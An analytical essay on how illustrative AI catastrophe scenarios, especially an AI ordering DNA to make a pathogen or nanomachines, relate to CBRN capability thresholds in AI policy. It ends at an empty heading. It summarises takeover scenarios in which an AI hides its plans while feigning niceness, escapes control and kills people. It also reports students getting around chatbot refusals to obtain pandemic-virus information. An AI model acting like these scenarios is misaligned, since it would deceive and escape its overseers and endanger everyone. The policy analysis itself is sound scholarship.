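# How illustrative catastrophe examples become regulatory targets in AI policy

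## Background: examples, thresholds and the question at issue

AI companies and lawmakers have begun to write particular catastrophes into their rules, most prominently those caused by weapons capable of mass killing, especially biological weapons. A developer may have to test whether its newest model would help someone make such a weapon, and add safeguards if it would. The older argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic was broader. It held that a sufficiently capable system could find some route to disaster, and many people who made it described an engineered pathogen when asked for an example. The same danger is therefore both an example in an argument and the target of a rule. This overlap is not enough to establish whether the rule came from the example, or whether the argument lost anything in the process.

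### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, and its developers cannot list in advance everything it will turn out to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written for governments, describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. That description doesn't help much in deciding whether a law covers a given company, so lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

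CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials that could cause mass harm. Such weapons could be involved in two different kinds of AI risk. Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system as a tool, such as a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions and cannot readily be stopped. In that case, the system itself might get a laboratory to make the pathogen. Refusing certain questions and screening customers are sensible precautions against the terrorist but would do little to stop such a system.

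Specialists have not settled where loss of control begins. Bengio and colleagues' glossary refers to "no clear path to regaining control", while a definition that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes from the same report is stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper acknowledges that a chatbot slipping past a guardrail technically counts. It also describes a remedy from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose researchers sort events into three bands. Deviation covers harm short of national consequences, bounded loss of control covers severe damage that people could still contain with difficulty, and strict loss of control covers maximally severe and permanent damage.

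Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available resources. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that testers who coax dangerous answers out of a model rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine. They recommend comparing at least three conditions (people with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model), and they measure uplift as a ratio:

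U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If 10% of unaided participants and 30% of aided ones complete a task, U is 3. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinity as a sign that the model has made an incapable person capable. The ratio doesn't show the absolute size of the increase, since U is also 3 when success rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, prefer to express added risk in absolute terms because the same percentage rise means far more deaths from heart disease than from shark attacks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

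A capability evaluation tests whether a model has, or is close to having, a dangerous ability. It may use exam questions, a simulated computer network for the model to attack, or an uplift study with human participants. Researchers cannot ethically have volunteers build a weapon, so for dangerous tasks like this they use harmless stand-ins and can only infer from the results what would happen with the real task.

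A capability threshold, or tripwire, is a stated ability that triggers required safeguards once a model has it. Several AI companies have one for models that would significantly help people with little scientific training make a biological weapon. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 53,000 of them to reach the Act's threshold in a week.

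### Examples and necessary steps

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that as AI systems get smarter, their actions will become harder to predict and their success easier to predict. Its example is Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Predicting Stockfish's moves would take a player at least as good as Stockfish, but no chess skill is needed to predict that it will beat almost anyone.

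Suppose a sceptic asks how Stockfish will beat him, and a friend suggests that it will trap his queen. The sceptic studies the position and correctly shows that the queen can escape. The forecast that Stockfish will win is as good as before, because nobody derived it from the queen trap. The trap was an illustrative example, a scenario meant to make a general claim believable, which the claim does not depend on. Stockfish's superior strength is a necessary step, a part of the argument that the conclusion needs. If the sceptic had shown that this copy of Stockfish has a fault and moves at random, there would be no reason left to expect it to win.

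*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the difference in terms of probability. A disaster that requires several conditions together is no more probable than the least probable of them. If any one of the conditions would be enough, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. In a hypothetical case with ten independent routes to a disaster, each with a 2% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Closing one route completely lowers this to 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. If the disaster instead required all ten conditions at once, ruling out one would reduce the risk to zero. Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* treats the dangers of AI as disjunctive, with several routes by which a system might become dangerously capable or gain autonomy, and several points at which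 it might turn against people.

None of this shows that the general argument is sound. The argument also requires, for instance, that developers will build such a system and that either the system or somebody directing it will have aims at odds with everyone else's. The same Forum entry cites Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who models the risk from power-seeking AI as a set of conditions that must all hold. The chess forecast also depends on premises. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the point with the world champion Garry Kasparov instead of a program, and says that he can predict the win because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and believes him strong enough to achieve it. A reader replied beneath the essay that a thermostat shows the same pattern, with a predictable temperature and unpredictable switching. The reader saw nothing mysterious in this, because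 we know that the device can do its job and we know from Kasparov's record that he can do his.

An AI system operating in the world has no such record, its aims may be unknown, and the rules are not written down. Starting resources matter too. An ordinary player with a full set of pieces will beat Stockfish if it has only a king and three pawns. So "how, exactly?" is a fair question, and the answers are some evidence, because they suggest that at least one route is open. Someone who could never name a plausible route would have grounds for doubt. But any single answer is weak evidence, and a critic who refutes one has achieved about as much as the sceptic who saved the queen. In the pathogen scenario that recurs in these debates, an AI system emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory that makes biological material to order. This is the same kind of example as the queen trap.

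### What a regulator can use

Suppose a legislature enacted the general claim as it stands, so that no company could release a system capable enough to be dangerous. Developers would not know what to test for, testers would not know which results were failures, and courts could not tell a violation from a difference of opinion. Inspectors could forbid every model or allow them all, depending on their attitude to the industry. A regulator needs a regulatory target, which is something it names in a rule, measures and acts on, but "could be dangerous" is a conclusion about a model that somebody still has to reach by other means.

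Even after regulators name a danger, they must define it more narrowly before they can use it as a threshold. Koessler and colleagues list the decisions this requires. Regulators must specify which harms are in scope and over what period; twelve months would suit the business year, but developing a biological weapon may take several years. They must also define what counts as causing the harm, since asking whether it would have happened without the model would bring in a vast number of marginal contributions. Finally, they must choose a baseline, which might or might not include the AI systems already on the market. An example told to persuade an audience already includes many of these details, because a story needs an actor, a method and victims. That is one plausible reason why examples would end up in rules, whether or not the people telling them intended it.

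The ideal measure would be risk itself. Under American aviation rules, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and regulators could in principle set a similar limit for AI. Koessler and colleagues would like to see such limits, but they find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide anything on their own because there are few past incidents to draw on. They therefore recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk estimates to help set them. To work out which capabilities could lead to a given harm, an analyst draws up a risk model, which maps the paths from what an AI system can do to people being hurt. A complete map is extremely difficult to make for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues allow that early ones may cover "a small number of key risk scenarios", which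 someone has to choose.

Compute thresholds avoid the choice, since the number of training operations isn't tied to any particular route to harm. Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate the number before training starts, and that outsiders such as the companies supplying the computers can check it. But they call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they want regulators to use it only as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. The proxy may be getting cruder. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it answers, which a count of training operations misses.

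The EU AI Act shows that a general concern can enter a statute without being tied to a particular weapon. Its definition of "systemic risk" refers only to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and the Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Regulators can use this threshold to decide whom to examine, but it doesn't specify what they should look for.

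Dangerous help is easier to measure for the listed weapons than for loss of control. A tester who wants to measure how much a model helps with biology can recruit novices, give half of them the model and compare the results. For loss of control, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the design of workable red lines as a research task. The difference is one of degree, because the biological thresholds are also imprecise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that its members' biological thresholds all depend on "significant" or "meaningful" help, with no agreement on how much help that is.

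### Descent

The first question is whether the examples caused the thresholds, or whether companies and lawmakers would have picked the same dangers at about the same time if nobody had used the pathogen story to illustrate what a very capable AI system might do. They might well have. Governments had laws and agencies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats long before language models existed, and biosecurity specialists had their own worries about who could obtain dangerous organisms. Company leaders and policymakers can also readily understand and check the risk of biological misuse, and that alone could have brought it to the top of a list.

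The best evidence that a threshold came from an example would be testimony or drafting papers in which the people who wrote the threshold name the scenario or those who told it. The next best would be that someone who used the example in argument later drafted a threshold or advised the drafters. Shared detail would count for more than a shared subject. A threshold about an AI system that orders a new organism on its own initiative would seem to come from the story, while one about a novice with a chatbot could have come from many other sources. The order of events is weak evidence by itself, because many things besides the example came before the threshold.

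Evidence that the threshold did not descend from the examples would include drafters giving different reasons in documents of the time, citations leading to a separate literature on biological weapons, and features that descent cannot explain, such as the presence of radiological and nuclear weapons on the list. The Frontier Model Forum's brief provides a small sample. Where it describes AI help to low-skilled attackers, it cites three works from 2023 and 2024 for similar discussions, and none of the older arguments about superintelligent systems. This is only slight evidence against descent, because the writers may not have cited what first made them worry, and the works they cited may themselves have origins in the older debate. An intermediate possibility is that the examples made biology a familiar worry and other people then decided what the threshold should contain.

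### Neglect

The second question is whether the thresholds draw attention away from the general capability concern, the worry that a sufficiently capable AI system could find one route or another to catastrophe. The answer does not depend on where the thresholds came from. A list written by biosecurity officials with no interest in superintelligence could still crowd out other concerns, and a list copied from the pathogen story might not.

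The danger of neglecting other risks arises when a risk counts under a law or policy because it is on that text's list. The plainest evidence of neglect would be a model or incident that most observers judge dangerous but that triggers no duty because the danger was not listed. Other signs would be a company or official presenting a pass on the biological tests as proof of general safety, a revised text dropping broad language from the earlier version, or safety teams moving staff and money from open-ended investigation to the listed items. Koessler and colleagues argue that thresholds set separately for different abilities, without a common measure of risk, may end up at different levels of risk and so misdirect safety work. They also warn regulators against neglecting harms merely because those harms are harder to measure.

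Evidence against the claim that illustrative examples become regulatory targets would include lists that name loss of control alongside weapons, catch-all clauses that regulators use, and duties that protect against catastrophe by any route, such as securing a model against theft or reporting serious incidents. A rise in work on catastrophic risk in general while the lists were becoming established would also count against it.

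A narrow list of weapons reduced coverage only if the realistic alternative was a broader rule rather than no rule. Loss of control might also have received less testing in any case, because it is so hard to define. A persuasive argument that the list caused neglect would therefore need evidence of displacement, such as a broader proposal that drafters turned down because they thought the list was enough.

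## Before 2022: a made-to-order organism as one imagined route

The scenario in which an AI system emails a DNA order to a laboratory is about twenty years old, and its first version did not involve disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted it in 2006 for a chapter on AI in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In the email announcing the draft chapter, he called it the "new standard introductory material" on friendly AI.

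### The 2008 chapter and the cost of detail

Much of the chapter argues that people underestimate what a mind far more capable than theirs could do. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's reliance on human hands to carry out its instructions, a common reassurance, would not hold it back for long. A mind running a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thought every 31 seconds, and would use that time to look for faster hands. In one way he described of finding them, the AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs, orders the DNA for them from a commercial laboratory, and gets somebody to combine what arrives, through payment or trickery. This produces a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom. Yudkowsky guessed that the whole process might take a week. The AI then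 rearranges matter for its own purposes, and people die because it has no reason to leave them out.

He put little weight on the details. The scenario was "strictly something I am thinking of", and he supposed he would find a better one if he had thousands of years to think. If one path were blocked, the AI would choose another. But he wanted readers to accept that the AI would look for "rapid infrastructure", a fast means of acting on the physical world at large scale. He used nanotechnology as his example because it would be fast and could make copies of itself from ordinary atoms.

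Before he told the story, Yudkowsky also warned readers that "added detail necessarily reduces the joint probability of the entire story", although people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, and he referred readers to his other chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had demonstrated the fallacy with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although a suspension with an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension with or without one.

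The 2008 pathway has about five steps. If each had an 80% chance of working once the previous ones had worked, the whole pathway would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of working. The general claim, that the AI could get fast control of the physical world somehow, is at least that probable, and more probable if any other way exists. Listeners tend to find the detailed story more believable, because the laboratory and the courier make the danger easy to picture, while "It will find a way" sounds like an evasion. A speaker who adds detail may therefore lead people to believe the story more than they should, and also gives sceptics five steps to dispute.

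### Bostrom's takeover plan

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a system far more intelligent than people might gain enough of an advantage to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group, outlines the four phases of his illustrative takeover scenario. First, researchers build a system that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. Second, the system takes over most of that work. Third, it makes a long-term plan in secret while pretending to be nice, escaping human control if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly.

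Bostrom's scenario needs a weapon only in its last phase. He allows for a self-replicating weapon made with either biotechnology or nanotechnology, and he reprints Yudkowsky's DNA-order steps in a box. Biology was therefore part of the scenario by 2014, as one of two interchangeable technologies.

Bostrom's case that the likely outcome is disaster comes two chapters later. Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a blog that discussed the book in a series of posts, describes that case as building on his claims about agency and about the goals a superintelligent agent might pursue. The case requires the AI to be able to win, but not in the way he described. Bostrom was also cautious about the book as a whole. In an otherwise admiring review, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that Bostrom admits in the preface that the book probably contains many mistakes.

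Some critics objected to the storytelling itself. Jaron Lanier, a technologist at Microsoft, told The New Yorker for its 2015 profile of Bostrom, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, that people worried about AI were "dramatizing their beliefs with an end-of-days scenario". He compared the worry to a religion. Replacing nanotechnology with something more familiar would not have answered this complaint, because it would apply to any doomsday scenario.

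### Two arguments from 2022

Yudkowsky returned to the emailed DNA in *AGI ruin* (June 2022), which lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the broad abilities of a human mind or better, would be lethal. The scenario appears under only one of them, the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system with some channel to the outside world could gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". The edition published by MIRI gives the story in a few lines. It starts as it did in 2008, with an order to a laboratory and a person who doesn't know whom he is working for. This time the machinery makes "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines that are still nanotechnology but act like a plague, spreading through the air, entering people's bodies and killing everyone at once.

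Yudkowsky also gave the scenario a stronger status than he had in 2008. He called it his "lower-bound model" of how such a system would kill everyone, meaning that a smarter system might do something better but could do at least this. Unlike an illustration, a lower bound has to be achievable. Yudkowsky thought this one was, based on existing analysis of what nanotechnology could physically do, and he wrote that these limits were "sufficient to carry the point". A chemist who showed that the machines could not work would therefore have refuted the lower bound, and Yudkowsky would have needed another route to replace it.

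Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for a similar conclusion the same year without assuming superintelligence or nanotechnology. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities were coordinating against people. He estimated that if a company trained the first such system around 2036, the computing power used in training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies until they had somewhere to run where people couldn't switch them off.

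This argument doesn't depend on bioweapons, which appear only in brackets as an example of the advanced weapons the copies might develop. Karnofsky offered his fuller account of the takeover "in the spirit of giving examples of how this might work", and said his concern was a huge, coordinated population of AIs.

TYPE III AUDIO, a service that records articles, lists Karnofsky's essay among the readings for a course on AI governance. He made the same case on a podcast in Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023). He later joined the AI company Anthropic, where, according to Clearer Thinking, another podcast, he works on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on which safeguards its models need. His role there is evidence that his general concern, that AI could defeat humanity, reached the drafters. It is weak evidence that the pathogen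 example did, because his best-known argument made so little use of it.

### From nanotechnology to disease

As late as mid-2022, a pathogen had only a minor part in the best-known accounts, and the people who told the story in most detail preferred nanotechnology. Their allies had been complaining about this for years. In 2013, a user of LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, called nanotechnology a burdensome detail and "needlessly science-fictional". Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a long essay responding to the arguments of 2022, quotes that comment. The essay takes AI risk seriously but considers such scenarios a common reason why other people do not, and it urges people in AI safety to write concrete cases for outsiders without the science fiction. Another forum user, who had reposted the 2008 steps as a persuasive example, warned that technology executives and perhaps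 policymakers would find them "very bizarre".

Between 2022 and 2025, the pathogen became the usual version of the story for outsiders. Yudkowsky's version for a general audience had changed a little by March 2023, when he wrote in *Time* that an AI confined to the internet could use emailed DNA orders to make artificial life forms, or could go straight to molecular manufacturing. Forum users were by then retelling the story with either an extraordinarily lethal virus or a bacterium with a diamond skin. In the book for the general public that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published in September 2025, the weapon was a virus.

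The most likely reason is that an engineered virus is easier to believe in than self-copying diamond machines, which don't exist. Listeners have only to imagine a worse version of a pandemic they have lived through. The virus example also gained a real-world counterpart in 2022 and 2023, when researchers began to show that existing AI tools could help someone who wanted to do harm with chemistry or biology.

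But a virus gives the AI only a weapon, whereas nanotechnology also gave it factories, which met the need for infrastructure that Yudkowsky had described in 2008.

### Whether the details matter

In a forum debate after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, one participant defended the emailed-DNA story by writing that "the details are not load bearing". Another replied that they were "extremely load bearing".

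Defenders can point out that the general argument starts from the power of general intelligence, not from a laboratory. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter restatement of Yudkowsky's argument, begins with the ability that let human brains do astrophysics although nothing in their evolution selected for it. Yudkowsky's list of lethalities also mentions other ways a system could become dangerous, such as manipulating people or hacking enough machines to build something smarter than itself, but several of them lead back to building a nanosystem.

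*Contra EY* (2022), a LessWrong post published a week after Yudkowsky's list, tested the claim that details can be swapped. It mainly objects that new technology requires trial and error, and that an AI without a body would depend on slow human hands for every trial. The post compares the proposed nanomachines with earlier inventions that had little to build on. The Wright brothers needed four years to make a working aeroplane, and mass production came 23 years later. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from the first synthesis to mass manufacture. On this view, even a brilliant AI would need decades of experiments.

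The post then considers other routes, including a robot army, a nuclear war started by deception, and a supervirus. It concludes that each one either is something people could already do without AI or needs the same long period of trial and error. This objection is stronger than refuting one example, because an obstacle shared by many routes counts against the general claim. The earlier calculation assumed ten independent routes to disaster, and closing one lowered the chance only from 18% to 17%. If a single obstacle blocked eight of the ten, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%.

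It is less clear that trial and error is such a bottleneck. The historical figures include years when few people were working on the problem or willing to pay for it, so they are a poor guide to how long the experiments must take. The post acknowledges that Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus, which it attributes to decades of earlier research. But an AI would have that research too. How many new experiments it would need depends on how much it could learn from existing ones, and the post doesn't establish this for viruses, which are much closer to existing technology than diamond machines are.

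Objections about chemistry can also become outdated. Yudkowsky noted that critics had doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he heard this less often after AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicted folding far better than any earlier one. *Contra EY* answered that AlphaFold could not handle complexes of several proteins or the other molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of many of these. That progress doesn't vindicate the scenario, because designing a working nanofactory is still much harder than predicting structures.

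The other half of the objection is that people could already attempt to make the supervirus. On this view, the route may be possible, but AI doesn't make much difference to it. Researchers can test that claim by measuring uplift.

Supply chains are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to replace the nanomachines with a virus. *Contra EY* uses the example of a pencil, which takes loggers, miners, railways, ships and power stations to make. An AI that killed everyone would lose the workers who keep its computers running. The research group AI Impacts similarly argues that if everyone dropped dead in the same second, as Yudkowsky imagines, the AI "would also likely doom itself". An AI that already had nanotechnology could avoid this problem, which is why nanotechnology mattered. A virus can replace it in an argument that an AI could kill a great many people, but not in the argument of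 *AGI ruin*, which holds that the AI could also carry on without human infrastructure.

Karnofsky's argument is stronger here. His AIs work inside the human economy for as long as they need, with people building the robots and running the laboratories, so they can tolerate failed experiments. But hundreds of millions of copies would have to coordinate, and people would have longer to notice and respond. Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but doubted that people would act on them in time.

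Nintil's essay tests the argument without its contested details. It assumes that nanotechnology beyond ordinary biology is impossible, that AI systems cannot rapidly improve themselves, and that they manipulate people no better than the best human con artist. It still finds plausible dangers in a system that thinks fast, forgets nothing and plans well. However, it assumes that somebody has given the system a hostile goal, so it supports only the part of the argument about what AI could do.

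The same Nintil essay objects to the argument that an AI will always find a way, because anyone who accepts this as an axiom has no reason to study how it might do so. People roughly know the laws of physics, and can guess that a hostile system would need money, computers and human helpers. The essay infers that making society more resilient would improve the odds of winning a conflict with such a system. If that is right, a rule aimed at one route would have some value even to people who worry about all of them.

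The critics have a strong case against treating the scenario, with its fast timetable and independence from people, as a lower bound. The weaker claim that a sufficiently capable AI could cause a catastrophe by some route still stands, because slower and more ordinary routes remain plausible. But a slow catastrophe would give people warnings and chances to intervene that a week-long one would not.

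### The 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes a section of fiction in which a company trains an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers' control and hides its activities. Sable eventually arranges the release of an engineered virus that leaves many survivors with cancer. As people rely more and more on AI to find treatments, Sable replaces human workers with robots. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one way events could go, and say they are confident about the ending but not the path.

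This plot avoids the supply-chain problem, because the virus weakens humanity but leaves the workforce in place until the AI can do without it. It also has far more steps than the email scenario, so by Yudkowsky's 2008 rule it is much less probable than the claim it illustrates.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who shares many of the book's worries, objected that the plot depends on a sudden technical breakthrough that makes Sable much more capable, which he thought made it sound like needlessly dramatic science fiction. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier raised a related problem with the book's argument. The claim that people will get only one chance to make such a system safe is much easier to believe if its abilities arrive suddenly than if they develop gradually. Neither reviewer found the virus the hardest part to accept. Readers commenting on Alexander's blog, Astral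 Codex Ten, argued about whether training can give an AI the goals its makers want and whether countries could agree to a treaty.

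## 2022 to mid-2023: demonstrations, testimony and the change of actor

While pathogens were replacing nanotechnology as the usual example in general arguments about AI catastrophe, two research groups tested what existing AI tools could do with dangerous chemistry and biology. By July 2023, a witness had cited both demonstrations to the US Senate.

### The drug company

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses machine learning to search for medicines. Ahead of a 2021 conference, Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to explain how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's staff had never considered the question. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, reprints the first page of the article that he, Fabio Urbina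 and two arms control specialists published about the result in 2022.

The company already had a program that proposed new molecules and scored them higher if they were likely to act on a disease and lower if they were likely to be toxic. For the conference, Urbina's team rewarded toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. They included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, along with many new molecules that the program predicted to be more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team used a 2015 Mac.

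Nobody made any of the molecules, and the toxicity figures were predictions. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-design methods, concludes that Urbina's team showed how easily someone could redirect such a program, but not that the new molecules were poisonous. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. This is a fair point, because someone who wants to use a nerve agent can already name one but lacks the means to make and handle it, and another 40,000 candidates don't help with that.

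The demonstration also gave no information about beginners, because the people running the program had built it. Urbina and colleagues called a non-human maker of chemical weapons feasible, but they based this on others' research into automated synthesis and had not tried it themselves.

### An hour with chatbots

The second demonstration tested whether chatbots, including GPT-4, would help someone without expertise to cause a pandemic. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described the test, a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both good and harmful ends. Students without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour with the chatbots.

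Together, the groups got the names of four viruses that specialists regard as pandemic threats and an outline of how someone might obtain them. Some chatbots occasionally refused to answer, but two groups got around the refusals and the third encountered none.

Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified any. The exercise was too limited to support that claim, and they disclosed most of its limits. They called it a qualitative exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and they kept no detailed records of the questions. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. None of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a pandemic, and the chatbots left out a serious obstacle to obtaining one of them. No student handled any biological material, so the exercise did not test what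 people could do with the chatbots' answers.

The exercise also had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much the chatbots helped. Students with an hour and a search engine might have found much the same information, since the chatbots drew on published science.

Soice and colleagues wanted outside specialists to test any new model larger than GPT-3 for catastrophic biological risk before its public release. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, which they thought made up less than 1% of the biomedical papers in PubMed, a large public database. Finally, they wanted every company that makes DNA to order to check what its customers are ordering.

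### Chatbots and design tools

In the same month, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguished two kinds of AI that might help someone misuse biology. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued that chatbots mainly make existing knowledge easier to use, so they could increase the number of people able to do harm. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and propose new proteins or other agents, mainly help people who are already skilled, and they could make the worst possible harm more severe. Together, the two could let many people do more harm than experts can do now, and Sandbrink thought that the worst designed pathogens might threaten humanity's existence.

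Sandbrink drew his account of chatbots from past weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons, possibly because its lead scientist misunderstood something basic that a chatbot could have explained. Sandbrink didn't think explanations would be enough, because laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people don't usually write down. A chatbot might supply the small adjustments that experienced workers know about, but it can't replace hands-on practice. He expected that AI systems that run experiments themselves would eventually remove some of these barriers, including the difficulty of keeping a large team secret, which had held back the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

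The two demonstrations fall on different sides of Sandbrink's division. Experts ran Urbina's program, a chemical equivalent of a design tool, while Soice's students had no expertise and used chatbots. Neither group tested whether AI could invent a new weapon and then teach a beginner to make it, though somebody who had heard about both demonstrations might conclude that it could. Sandbrink described the risks as still largely speculative. He pointed out that the MIT exercise had no group working from the internet alone, and he asked for studies that included one.

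### From extinction to biology in Washington

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of leading AI companies. The statement didn't explain how AI might cause extinction, and it mentioned pandemics only as a comparison for how seriously to take the risk.

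Two months later the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Electronic Privacy Information Center, *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies*, 2023). They promised to red-team their new models, which means deliberately trying to get dangerous or unwanted behaviour out of them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five subjects that deserve "significant attention". The first is biological, chemical and radiological risks, including the ways a system could "lower barriers to entry" for weapons. The others, in order, are cyber capabilities, the use of tools and control of physical systems, the ability of models to copy themselves, and societal risks such as discrimination.

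This list was broad. Two of its five subjects, self-copying and the control of physical systems, belong to the older worry about an AI that acts for itself, and the companies also agreed to test in "other safety areas". But the accompanying fact sheet already had a narrower emphasis, describing the largest AI risks as ones "such as biosecurity and cybersecurity", according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies promised to look for dangerous abilities and report on their testing, but the commitments set no threshold at which they had to stop.

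Four days after the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) divided AI risks into short, medium and long term. The short-term risks were bias, privacy and misinformation. In the medium term, which he put at two to three years, people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". In the long term, highly autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole. He mentioned that he had signed the May statement, and then asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term.

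He described six months of work with biosecurity experts, who had found that the AI systems of the time could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that systems would supply all the missing steps within two to three years (between July 2025 and July 2026) unless companies added safeguards.

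Amodei expected such fast progress because the power of AI systems was growing quickly. He measured that power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing by two to five times a year, their speed was doubling every one or two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these figures give growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 400 times over two years. But they measure what goes into a model, which is far from showing that it could help someone make a weapon. A system 400 times more powerful might explain every stage of a procedure to a user who still lacked the practical skill to carry it out. The testimony has no data to settle this, because Amodei gave the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. His caution was reasonable,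 but it meant that the public had to take the estimate on trust until researchers ran controlled trials.

His recommendations were broader than his warning. He wanted a policy that dealt with biology and also provided "a framework for addressing as many other risks as possible". In the tests he proposed, however, misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials "should have top priority", while the regime "could" include tests of whether a system could escape control.

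The senators didn't keep biological risks separate from the risks of autonomous AI. In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a record of the hearing, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, says that "the science fiction image" of an out-of-control device that might create pandemic viruses holds his constituents' attention. Later, after crediting the witnesses with warnings about viruses and toxic chemicals, he says that superhuman AI suggests to him a system that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". Amodei separated the two in his answer, expecting biological risks in two to three years and risks from truly autonomous models after that, though perhaps not long after. Some press coverage lost the distinction. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) added in its headline that the risk could cause human extinction, which was more than Amodei had claimed.

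### The change of actor

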